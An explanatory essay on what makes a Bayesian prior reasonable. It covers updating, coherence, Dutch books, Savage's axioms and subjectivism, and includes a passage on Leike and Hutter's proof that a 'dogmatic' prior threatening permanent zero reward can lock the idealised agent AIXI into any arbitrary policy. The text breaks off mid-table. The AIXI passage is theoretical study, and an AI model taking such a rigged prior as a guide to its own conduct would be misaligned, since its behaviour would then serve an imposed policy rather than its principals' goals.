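# What makes a prior reasonable, and why the term has no agreed definition

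## Prior beliefs, updating and choice

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. An agent is anything that has beliefs and acts on them, such as a person. The idea of a prior comes from Bayesian theory, which treats belief as a matter of degree. For example, a person gives rain some probability and raises it as clouds gather. Statisticians use priors to draw conclusions from data, economists use them to model decisions, and philosophers use them to explain how evidence supports a theory. Many of these writers add that a prior should be "reasonable", because someone who reasons faultlessly from absurd probabilities will reach absurd conclusions, but they have never agreed on what the word requires.

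### From a prior to a choice

Suppose Ruth has an urn and cannot see inside. It is either urn A, which holds three red balls and one white, or urn B, which holds one red ball and three white. Ruth knows the man who set up the game and thinks he favours B, so she gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6. These numbers are her prior. Philosophers call such degrees of belief credences.

She is about to draw one ball. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. For a red ball, the likelihood of A is 0.75 and that of B is 0.25. Multiplying Ruth's prior for each urn by the probability of each colour gives four possibilities, which sum to 1:

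| | Red ball | White ball |
|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Urn B | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The ball is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the change of belief that should follow into simple steps. Ruth drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, which here means the whole white column. She then scales up what remains by a common factor until it sums to 1 again. The red column sums to 0.45, so A gets 0.30 / 0.45, or 2/3, and B gets 1/3. These new probabilities are her posterior, and the rule that produced them is conditionalization. The common factor has a rationale: a red ball is what Ruth would see in both of the surviving possibilities, so seeing it gives her no ground for changing the ratio between them. "A and red" was twice as probable as "B and red" before the draw, and it still is. Bayes' theorem packs the same calculation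 into one line:

P(A given red) = P(red given A) × P(A) / P(red) = 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.45 = 2/3

Now someone offers Ruth a bet. She gains 60 dollars if the urn is A and loses 60 if it is B, or she can decline. To choose, she needs a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how much she values it. Suppose her utility equals the dollars she gains or loses. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Before the draw, the bet was worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 60, or −12, and declining was worth 0. After the red ball, the bet is worth +20, so she should take it. If the ball had been white, her probability for A would have fallen to 2/11 and the bet would have been worth about −38. A policy is a rule for what an agent does after each possible history of observations. Ruth's policy is to accept after red and decline after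 white. Decision theorists usually lay out such problems as a table with actions down the side and states of the world along the top; Thoma does so for someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy.

Paul sees the same draw as Ruth, knows the same facts about the balls and values money as she does, but he started with a probability of only 0.1 for urn A. The red ball raises it to 0.25, so the bet is worth −30 to him and he declines. Neither has reasoned incorrectly. In this game, any prior above 0.25 for urn A makes it best to accept after a red ball, and any prior above 0.75 makes it best to accept after either colour. A prior rationalises a policy when the policy maximises expected utility under that prior, so "never bet", "always bet" and "bet only on red" each have a prior that rationalises them. No prior that takes the description of the urns as certain rationalises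 "bet only on white", but one that allows for swapped labels can.

### What people mean by "a prior"

Ruth's 0.4 was a prior relative to one draw. If she puts the ball back and draws again, her prior for the new draw is 2/3, and a second red ball raises her probability to 6/7. In the everyday sense of the word, a prior is whatever an agent believes before seeing new evidence, and it may already reflect a good deal of earlier evidence.

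Ruth's 0.4 also drew on what she knew about her host. If we removed that knowledge and everything else she has ever learned, we would be left with her initial prior, or ur-prior, which is the set of probabilities she has, or that a theorist models her as having, before any evidence. Real people may not have one. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham distinguishes several readings of the term. An ur-prior might be the credences a person actually started with, though a being that had always existed would have no starting point. It might be any function that, combined with the person's evidence at each time, yields her credences at that time. On this reading, someone may have several ur-priors or none. Or it might represent her evidential standards, meaning her dispositions about what to conclude from given evidence.

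An ur-prior is useful when people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth misjudges the first red ball and raises her credence to 0.9, then draws a white one. If she conditionalizes from her current credence, she ends up at 0.75, which still reflects the error. If she goes back to her original 0.4 and conditionalizes on both balls, she ends up at 0.4, since one red and one white cancel out. Meacham counts this sort of correction among the main reasons for preferring a rule that starts from an ur-prior.

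Working statisticians often don't treat a prior as a statement of belief. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, treat it as one of the assumptions of a model, which "does not need to represent the statistician's personal degree of belief". They consider every model used in their field, social science, to be false, so a statistician who spreads a total probability of 1 over the settings of such a model does not believe that one of those settings is true. On their account, the prior is a regularization device, which makes the estimates less sensitive to quirks of the data. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, add that a prior may encode relevant background information, or imitate a non-Bayesian method so that its implications are easier to see.

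An assumption of this sort can be tested. The statistician fits the model, simulates new data from it and looks for systematic differences between the simulated and real data. When Gelman and his colleagues studied income and voting in the American states, they began with a model in which income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that it did not fit. After they let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. If a prior is a modelling assumption, then, whether it is reasonable depends largely on whether the model works. Reasonableness is harder to judge when the prior is supposed to be a belief.

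### Coherence

Most Bayesians agree on at least two demands on belief, and together they make up coherence. One applies at each moment: an agent's credences must obey the axioms of probability. That is,

- no claim has a probability below 0;
- a claim that is true in every possibility has probability 1;
- if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

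The other requirement applies over time. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, must conditionalize, so that her new probability for any claim X equals her old probability for "X and E" divided by her old probability for E. The rule does not apply if E had probability zero, because the division is then undefined. Some authors use "coherence" only for the axioms.

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. The Stanford entry gives an example in which an agent has credence 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to more than 1. If her credences set the prices she will pay, she will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends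 105 dollars to get 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that any betting prices that break the axioms allow a Dutch book and, with suitable limits on the bets allowed, prices that obey them do not.

A similar trap awaits someone who plans to break the rule of conditionalization. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and it is easy to run on Ruth. Suppose she intends, on seeing red, to move to 1/2 for urn A instead of 2/3. Before the draw a bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices that she considers fair:

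- 36 dollars for a ticket worth 120 if the urn is A and the ball is red;
- 44 dollars for a ticket worth 80 if the ball is white;
- 9 dollars for a ticket worth 20 if the ball is red.

She has paid $89. If the ball is white, she collects $80. If it is red, she collects $20, and the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for $60, which she now considers a fair price. Either way she receives $80 and loses $9.

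How much these arguments prove is disputed. Ruth can avoid every loss by refusing to bet, and an incoherent agent may meet someone who offers her the opposite bets, which guarantee her a gain. The argument against non-conditionalizers also assumes that the agent settled on her deviant plan in advance and that the things she might learn are mutually exclusive. Defenders commonly reply that the monetary loss is only a symptom. In their view, the agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 has in effect put two different values on the same prospect, which is a fault even if nobody offers her a bet. This seems the better reading, but it makes the case against a deviant updating plan weaker than the case against breaking the axioms, because an agent with such a plan makes the two valuations at different times.

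In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage began with only an agent's preferences among acts, where an act fixes a consequence for every possible state of the world. He proposed seven postulates for those preferences. One is the sure-thing principle, which *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains by saying roughly that outcomes that will occur whichever act the agent chooses should not affect her preferences. If two bets pay the same when the ball is white, Ruth should choose between them by comparing only what they pay when it is red. Savage proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all seven postulates exactly when there is a probability function and a utility function such that she ranks acts by their expected utility. The probability function is unique. The utility function is also unique, according to *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected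 Utility* (2017), except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Savage's theorem shows only that an agent who satisfies the postulates behaves *as if* she had these probabilities and utilities. She need not be aware of either, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allow that the derived functions might not match her real beliefs and desires at all, but judge that such a match is usually the best explanation of her preferences. The probabilities are also unique only given one agent's preferences. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* notes that "quite arbitrary assignments of probabilities" are compatible with Savage's axioms, so Ruth and Paul can both satisfy every postulate while assigning different probabilities.

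Savage's theorem and the Dutch book share a weakness, which Christensen (2001) points out in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*. Both depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and it is not clear that preferences have anything to do with whether a belief is a good one. Some philosophers therefore defend the axioms by appeal to accuracy instead. If we measure the error of the agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 by the squared distance of each credence from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, then credences of 0.725 and 0.275 would have been slightly more accurate whichever way the claim turned out. She could have worked this out without any evidence about the claim.

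### Fitting together and making sense

Philosophers distinguish coherence, which is how well attitudes fit together, from whether the attitudes are sensible in the first place. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, call the first structural rationality and the second substantive rationality, or "reasonableness". They illustrate the difference with two brothers, Tom and Tim, each of whom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he himself cannot fly, while Tim believes that he can. Tim's beliefs fit together and Tom's do not, so Tim is more structurally rational. But Tim is less substantively rational, because two of his beliefs go against all his evidence and only one of Tom's does.

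A substantively rational person can also be wrong. In another of their cases, a customer asks for a gin and tonic and the barman serves petrol that looks and smells exactly like one. The customer is perfectly rational to drink it, because substantive rationality depends on the available evidence, not on the facts. Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of rationality. John Broome has argued that rationality consists in coherence alone, and on that view Tim's only failing is that he is wrong about the world. Fogal and Worsnip reply that this leaves out a criticism we plainly make of people like Tim.

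The demand that priors be reasonable seems to be a demand for substantive rationality, and it is clear enough what that would involve for everyday priors. If Ruth is asked why she gives urn A a probability of 2/3, she can say that she started at 0.4 and drew a red ball. If she is asked about the 0.4, she can cite what she knows of her host and, if pressed, explain how she weighed that knowledge. But each answer relies on an earlier prior, and the questions eventually reach a prior that precedes all evidence. If substantive rationality means responding well to one's evidence, it is hard to see what it could mean for that first prior.

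An agent's initial prior can still matter after she has seen a lot of evidence. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, and wonders about the next one. If her initial prior treated the colour of each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin, she learns nothing about the next raven from the first hundred and still gives black a probability of 1/2. Other priors would make her nearly certain of black, and some would make her expect a change of colour. All of these priors obey the probability axioms, and she can update any of them correctly by conditionalization. Coherence determines how she should update her prior, which leaves the question of what, if anything, determines the prior she should start with.

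## How a suitable prior can justify almost any behaviour

On a simple definition, someone behaves rationally if her behaviour maximises expected utility under some prior. The main problem is that this prior need not match what she believes or be sensible. Ruth and Paul both count as rational, although one bets and the other declines. How much behaviour the definition excludes depends on what the agent is allowed to be uncertain about.

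### Rain, and what else might happen

Suppose a woman is about to leave the house. She can take her umbrella, leave it at home or destroy it, and these are her utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | 5 | 3 |
| Leave it | 0 | 4 |
| Destroy it | −1 | −1 |

Let p be her probability of rain. Taking the umbrella is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, and leaving it is worth 4(1 − p), or 4 − 4p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so she should take the umbrella if p is higher and leave it if p is lower. Destroying it is worth −1 whatever p is, while taking it is always worth at least 3, so no prior supports destroying it. Decision theorists call an option dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Taking the umbrella and leaving it both dominate destroying it.

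The definition therefore rules out some behaviour in this case, even though it lets her choose any value of p. If she snaps the umbrella over her knee, either she is irrational or the table is wrong.

The table may well be wrong, because it assumes that she knows what each action leads to and is unsure only about the weather. Suppose she also thinks there may be a curse on anyone who leaves home without first breaking an umbrella. This adds a third column, in which taking and leaving the umbrella are each worth −21 and destroying it is still worth −1. Let q be her probability that the curse is real. Suppose that if it isn't, rain has probability 1/2, so taking the umbrella is worth 4. Taking it is now worth 4(1 − q) − 21q, or 4 − 25q. If q is above 1/5, this is less than −1, leaving it is worse still, and destroying it is her best option.

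She likes being dry as much as she did before, and she dreads disaster as anyone would. Only her beliefs about what her actions cause have changed. Whoever draws up the table decides which beliefs about causes to admit. If any such belief is allowed, domination no longer rules out any action, because the table can always include a column in which the favoured action is the only safe one.

Given her prior, going out even once with her umbrella intact would risk disaster, so the rational course is to break an umbrella every morning. She therefore never finds out that nothing would happen, although a single trip would show her.

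### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a theorem about this kind of trap for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment is the rule that determines the observations and rewards, given its actions. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts from a universal prior, which gives a positive probability to every environment in a very large class that includes all the computable ones. It conditionalizes on what it sees and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. AIXI is not computable, so no real machine could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal behaviour.

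*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI may never recover from a bad prior, even though it never rules out any computable environment.

Their proof starts with any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish. Call it π. It also starts with any universal prior. If AIXI averages the predictions of all the environments, weighted by their prior probabilities, the result is a single set of predictions called a universal mixture, written ξ (xi). Leike and Hutter then construct one more environment, ν (nu), to enforce the policy. As long as the agent does what π prescribes, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities given by ξ. From the agent's first departure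 onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Then they combine the two in a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε (epsilon) is any small positive number. Every environment that had a positive probability under the old prior still has one, multiplied by ε/2, so the new prior is universal too. If ε is 0.1, the weights on ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.05. The definition of a universal prior allows weights that don't add up to 1, and the ratio of 10 to 1 is what matters. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 10/11 (about 0.909) for ν and 1/11 (about 0.091) for ξ.

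The agent could only shift weight away from ν by seeing something less probable under ν than under ξ. Ruth's red ball raised her probability for urn A because it was three times as likely to come from A as from B. But ν copies ξ as long as the agent follows π, so every observation is equally likely under both, and the ratio of their weights is still 10 to 1 after a million steps.

Leike and Hutter measure the value of a policy as a weighted average of its future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has followed π so far and that, under ξ, the value of continuing with π is more than ε, which here is 0.1.

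- If the agent continues, it can expect the same under ν as under ξ, so continuing is worth more than 0.1.
- If it departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most 10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1, or about 0.091.

Departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε, so the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" calls such a prior dogmatic because the prospect of hell (zero reward forever) makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

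Consider an agent with two levers. The left lever actually gives an average reward of 0.3 and the right lever 0.9, and neither leads to hell. Suppose the agent has a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 that enforces the policy "always pull left". Even if the agent were sure that the right lever would give 0.9 if there were no hell, it would value pulling right at only 0.9/11, or about 0.08, so it pulls left forever. Its beliefs about the left lever may still be very accurate. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but the proof doesn't cover actions that AIXI doesn't take.

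The agent can also do worse than chance. Suppose its task is to predict a sequence of binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π is a policy that gets only every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI predicts a third of the digits correctly, while an agent guessing at random would get half right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that theorists once conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, and cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI keeps to a policy that isn't optimal.

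*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves the result again without using an environment that imitates a whole mixture of others. Instead, each environment gets its own twin, which behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell if it departs. The new prior moves a share of 1 − ε of each environment's probability to its twin. Departing is then worth at most ε, while continuing is worth more than ε. As before, the agent cannot tell an environment from its twin while it follows π.

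### How far the result reaches

The proof requires an upper limit on rewards. Without one, the agent might depart from π in pursuit of an enormous reward, even if it saw only one chance in eleven of getting it. Leike and Hutter also assume that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. The policy must be computable, since otherwise the environment that enforces it might not belong to the class that the prior covers. The agent must also expect the policy to yield more than ε. If it comes to expect less, it has little to lose by departing from the policy and may do so.

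Even with a bad prior, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about its next reward, because it is then so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it", as Leike and Hutter put it. An agent's performance also approaches the best possible if it knows it can always get back from any situation to any other, and looks further and further ahead as time goes on. Such an agent gives no weight to permanent punishment. But these are special cases, and Leike and Hutter conclude that any Bayesian learner that considers environments that react to its actions is susceptible to a bad prior if we can choose its prior probabilities freely.

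The result is even stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning one that cares only about its first m steps. Such an agent can have only finitely many histories, and a universal prior leaves some chance of reward after each of them, so we can choose an ε that is smaller than the expected value of π in every case. The agent then always has too much to lose by deviating from π. The policy no longer needs to be computable, either, because a finite list can record what it does in every possible situation. Leike and Hutter sum this up as "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI". For any policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI, if it starts out on the policy, has no other optimal action at any point in its life.

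A similar result holds for an agent with an unlimited lifetime. For any computable policy π and any margin of error, there is a universal prior under which AIXI achieves a value within that margin of π's in every environment. Since distant rewards count for little, AIXI only needs to imitate π until the remaining rewards barely matter.

Each policy needs its own dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter also found a single prior, the indifference prior, that makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime. Suppose the agent has two buttons and a lifetime of m steps. One way to define a universal prior is to feed random digits as a program into a universal machine, which can run any program, so the prior depends on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter choose a machine that uses the first m random digits to scramble the buttons. At each step, a 1 swaps the two buttons and a 0 leaves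 them alone. Whichever button the agent presses, the environment is equally likely to receive either signal, so the agent's choices don't change what it can expect and every policy is optimal. The proof no longer works if the agent lives longer than m steps and the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind both priors as unnatural, though they had no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

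Domination excluded destroying the umbrella before the curse came in, but it can't exclude even the worst policies once every computable environment is allowed. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is the umbrella test again, with a column for every environment. Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including breaking an umbrella every day. Suppose a rival does better than some policy π in at least one environment. Then the two must choose differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that chooses as π does and 0 forever to an agent that chooses differently. π does better than its rival there, so the rival doesn't dominate it. Leike and Hutter call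 such environments the "buddies" of π.

### Acting as if one had a prior

A theorem in statistics also connects domination with priors, and it is often cited as an argument for Bayesian decision theory. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible set of data, and its risk is its expected loss, which depends on the unknown facts. A rule is inadmissible if another rule dominates it, meaning that the other rule's risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. Henrik Hult writes in his lecture notes that of course one should not use an inadmissible rule.

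A Bayes rule is one that minimises expected loss under some prior. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that under weak conditions, for any other rule, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher whatever the facts are. So a statistician who uses only Bayes rules loses nothing by it. Such results are called complete class theorems.

Ruth's game shows how it works. Her four policies have these average gains in dollars:

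| | If the urn is A | If the urn is B |
|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only on red | 45 | −15 |
| Always bet | 60 | −60 |
| Bet only on white | 15 | −45 |

Betting only on red is better than betting only on white for either urn, so it dominates that policy. No policy dominates any of the other three, and those are exactly the three that some prior can rationalise.

The reason is visible on a graph that plots each policy as a point, with its gain under urn A on the horizontal axis and its gain under urn B on the vertical axis. If Ruth can also choose between policies at random, her options fill the four-sided figure whose corners are these points. The undominated options lie along its upper right edge, which runs from "never bet" through "bet only on red" to "always bet". A prior corresponds to a set of parallel lines, each joining points with the same expected gain under that prior.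 The best policy is the last point that such a line touches as it moves up and to the right across the figure. Because the figure has no dents, every point on the upper right edge is the last one touched for some slope, and therefore for some prior. The slopes of the edge's two stretches correspond to probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 for urn A, where Ruth's best policy changes.

This argument shows that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule when there are finitely many possible states of the world. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes how the connection weakens when there are infinitely many. Suppose someone estimates an unknown quantity by averaging several measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, and wants to minimise the squared error. The average is admissible, but no ordinary prior yields it. It comes from a prior spread evenly over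 the whole number line, whose total probability is infinite rather than 1. Under some conditions every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules, but such a limit can be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for estimates of several quantities at once. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the connection by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

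These refinements widen the class of priors, but they leave open which prior an agent should have and whether she has one at all. Suppose Ruth gives no probability to either urn and picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. She never bets, since that guarantees her 0 and every other policy could lose on average. Her behaviour is the same as that of Paul, who never bets because he thinks urn A is improbable. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues more generally that a person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that don't fit expected utility theory, yet always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. This is true even if she uses Wald's own rule of minimising the worst possible risk.

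The AI safety researchers Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni conclude that arguments from domination, among which they include Dutch books and complete class theorems, show that someone whose behaviour fits no combination of prior and utility function is disposed to make choices that are certain to turn out worse than others she could have made. These arguments don't show that she has to write down probabilities and calculate with them, and they don't favour any particular prior. The prior that rationalises her decisions afterwards "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse".

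Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of a person with imprecise probabilities. Suppose Ruth will say only that the probability of urn A is between 0.2 and 0.5. Throughout that range, betting only on red is better than always betting. Compared with never betting, it loses 3 dollars on average if the probability is 0.2 and gains 15 if it is 0.5, so her beliefs don't settle whether she should bet only on red or never bet. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a decision rule for such cases that says which plans are permissible and lets the agent pick among them, perhaps on moral grounds. If Ruth disapproves of gambling, she may pick "never bet", and she is still safe from sure loss. An observer could then attribute to her a probability of 0.1 for urn A, even though that is outside her range and she would reject it if asked.

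A prior that an observer makes up to fit Ruth's choices cannot also be her reason for making them. If the question were only whether her choices are consistent with one another, it wouldn't matter whether she really holds that prior. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that justifying a choice of beliefs requires principles of another kind, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

### When the utilities are free as well

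Any behaviour is even easier to rationalise if the utilities can also vary. The woman with the umbrella may not believe in a curse and may just enjoy destroying umbrellas. If we change both entries in her bottom row from −1 to 10, destroying the umbrella becomes the best choice for every value of p.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a general version of this argument against the idea that a highly capable AI system must pursue goals because theorems about coherence require it to maximise expected utility. Any policy maximises expected utility, whatever the agent believes, if the utility function assigns 1 to every complete course of events in which the agent acts as the policy prescribes and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that others had made this observation before Shah, and gives the example of a creature that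 just twitches, which few people would say was pursuing a goal. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines what a utility function can be defined over. A traveller might pay 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another 50 to go on to Berkeley and 50 more to return to San Francisco. If her utilities are defined over states of the world at a moment, she seems incoherent, because she has paid 150 dollars to end up where she started. If they are defined over whole courses of events, she may like travelling in circles, and no choices she made could count as incoherent.

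A ban on utilities of the second kind would exclude some sensible aims. Ngo mentions an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment need not show whether she has succeeded. The ban would also achieve little, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She is older and has new memories, and no theorem rules out her caring about these differences. Ngo has since added a note to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* saying that he doubts his two definitions are useful but stands by the broad argument.

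Arguments about free utilities and free priors reach similar conclusions, but a remedy for one doesn't address the other. Requiring every prior to be reasonable wouldn't affect the woman who likes to destroy umbrellas, since her behaviour doesn't depend on any unusual belief. The dogmatic prior can still justify the agent's behaviour if we fix the utilities, because Leike and Hutter's agent maximises only an ordinary reward that is settled in advance. A woman who fears a curse may behave just like one who enjoys breaking things, which is one reason it is hard to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

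The woman who enjoys breaking umbrellas has an odd taste, and it is debatable whether a taste can be irrational. The other woman has a belief about the world that is presumably false, and she has no evidence for it. People who call a prior unreasonable are objecting to this kind of belief. Yet she may be coherent, and she may have given the truth some probability from the start.

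## Requiring only consistency and an open mind

A strict subjective Bayesian holds that rationality requires only coherence, and so would find nothing irrational in the woman who fears a curse. Writers usually credit this view to Savage and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated all probabilities as personal opinions. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, report that economists also adopted it and count anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms as having rational beliefs, whatever she believes. Economists wanted to avoid "murky and potentially endless discussions" of what rationality truly is, and to have a theory that covered as many kinds of behaviour as possible.

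### Why stop at coherence

Those are reasons of convenience. A more principled argument concerns what could justify any further requirement. In *Why Subjectivism?*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson distinguishes two ways of judging credences. On the approach she calls telic, credences are rational if they serve the aims of inquiry, such as accuracy or success in action. Dutch book arguments are telic, since they show that an incoherent agent would lose money. On the approach she calls poric, from a Greek word for the means to an end, credences are rational if the agent's means of finding things out warrant them.

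Subjectivism looks hopeless when judged by an agent's aims, because someone who is almost sure that the sun won't rise tomorrow will probably be inaccurate and make bad plans, however coherent she is. It looks much stronger when judged by her means of inquiry. Suppose an agent's only means are reason and observation, and both work perfectly. Reason settles every question that she can answer without looking at the world, such as those of mathematics, and observation settles what she has observed. Neither settles anything else, including anything about the future. So even after she has seen a hundred black ravens, reason and observation don't warrant any particular credence about the color of the next one. Real people observe and reason less well than she does, so they are in no better position.

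To resist this argument, someone would have to find another source of knowledge or a way of combining these two. Testimony doesn't help much, because it only passes on what other people have found out, and nobody has observed the future. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921 that we can use reason to determine how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, replied in 1926 that he could not perceive these relations between evidence and hypothesis. He suspected that other people couldn't either, since they agreed so little about them.

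Gilboa and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in economics. Economists often imagine a single list of states of the world that covers everything an agent might be unsure of, including any information she might receive. She would have to form a prior over that list before receiving any information, so she would have nothing to base it on. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a rational person may sometimes have no precise prior at all, whereas a subjectivist can conclude that any coherent prior will do.

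The argument from means leads to scepticism about induction, as de Canson acknowledges. If we have no grounds for criticising the woman who fears a curse, we also have no grounds for being confident that the sun will rise. De Canson knows of no contemporary defence in print of the claim that coherence is enough, and the best-known subjectivists wanted more than coherence. Ramsey said that beliefs should agree with the facts as well as with one another. De Finetti recommended assessing forecasters for competence and care, and the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey described assigning probabilities as an art of judgement. The argument shows how hard it is to justify a stricter standard, but not that people who apply one are making a mistake, unless we assume that a standard needs this kind of justification.

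### The student and the conspiracy theorist

Gilboa and colleagues test subjectivism with the example of a graduate student who assigns probability 1 to being one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' theorem, but his prior probability of being anything less was zero, and multiplying zero by a likelihood gives zero. He concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to recognise the depth of his ideas. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout, yet Gilboa and his colleagues think we would agree that he is delusional. They add that rationality doesn't require anyone to like the smell of tobacco, but it does rule out believing that smoking is harmless.

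Dietrich and List (2012), in *Reasons for (prior) belief in Bayesian epistemology*, describe a conspiracy theorist who assigns a high prior probability to a far-fetched theory. Most of us think him less reasonable than someone who assigns it a low one, but in purely Bayesian terms he may be "impeccably rational". Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues defend Bayesian methods, but in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* they readily admit that coherence doesn't identify which credences are reasonable. They use the old example of a person who thinks every morning that the world will very probably end that afternoon.

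A natural amendment to subjectivism would forbid certainty before the evidence is in. This would rule out the student's prior, but not necessarily those of the conspiracy theorist and the person who expects the end of the world, who need not be certain.

### Leaving room for doubt

A prior is regular if it gives every possibility under consideration a probability above zero. The British statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to use such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley thought we should allow some small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If we gave it a probability of zero, we would not change our minds even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

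The rule needs a limit, because an agent who conditionalizes becomes certain of her evidence. It can be restricted to her initial prior, or to whatever she hasn't yet observed. The rule is also harder to justify than it looks. David Lewis pointed out that an agent who gives a possibility zero credence knows she can never learn that it is true. Abner Shimony argued that if she bets accordingly, she risks a loss with no possible gain. De Canson cites Alan Hájek's reply, in which an omniscient god puts all her credence on the actual world. This god can't learn that she is wrong and would bet anything on being right, but neither makes her worse off.

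According to de Canson, certainty is justified for the god and not for us because she has a means of finding out which world is actual and we don't. But if lacking this means rules out certainty, it seems to rule out being 90 or 50 per cent confident too. The reason for requiring an open mind is therefore also a reason for thinking that no credence about the unobserved is warranted.

Suppose we adopt the rule anyway and the student follows it. He now puts the odds at a million to one in favor of his being a genius rather than an ordinary student. He also accepts that an ordinary student is ten times as likely to fail an exam as a genius is. By Bayes' theorem, each failure divides his odds by ten. After six failures the odds are even, and after a seventh they are ten to one against him, so a modest amount of evidence is enough to change his mind.

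But the rule requires only some doubt, however small. If his odds start at 10^60 to one, he needs sixty failures to reach even odds, and most universities wouldn't let him take that many exams. So although his prior is regular, in practice he is as deluded as before.

He can also protect his belief with much less confidence than that. Suppose he allows a small chance that his examiners are jealous and fail a genius as often as they fail anyone else. This table gives his odds as relative weights, with the weight of "ordinary" kept at 1:

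| | Ordinary | Genius, fair examiners | Genius, jealous examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of failing each exam | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Weight after six failures | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

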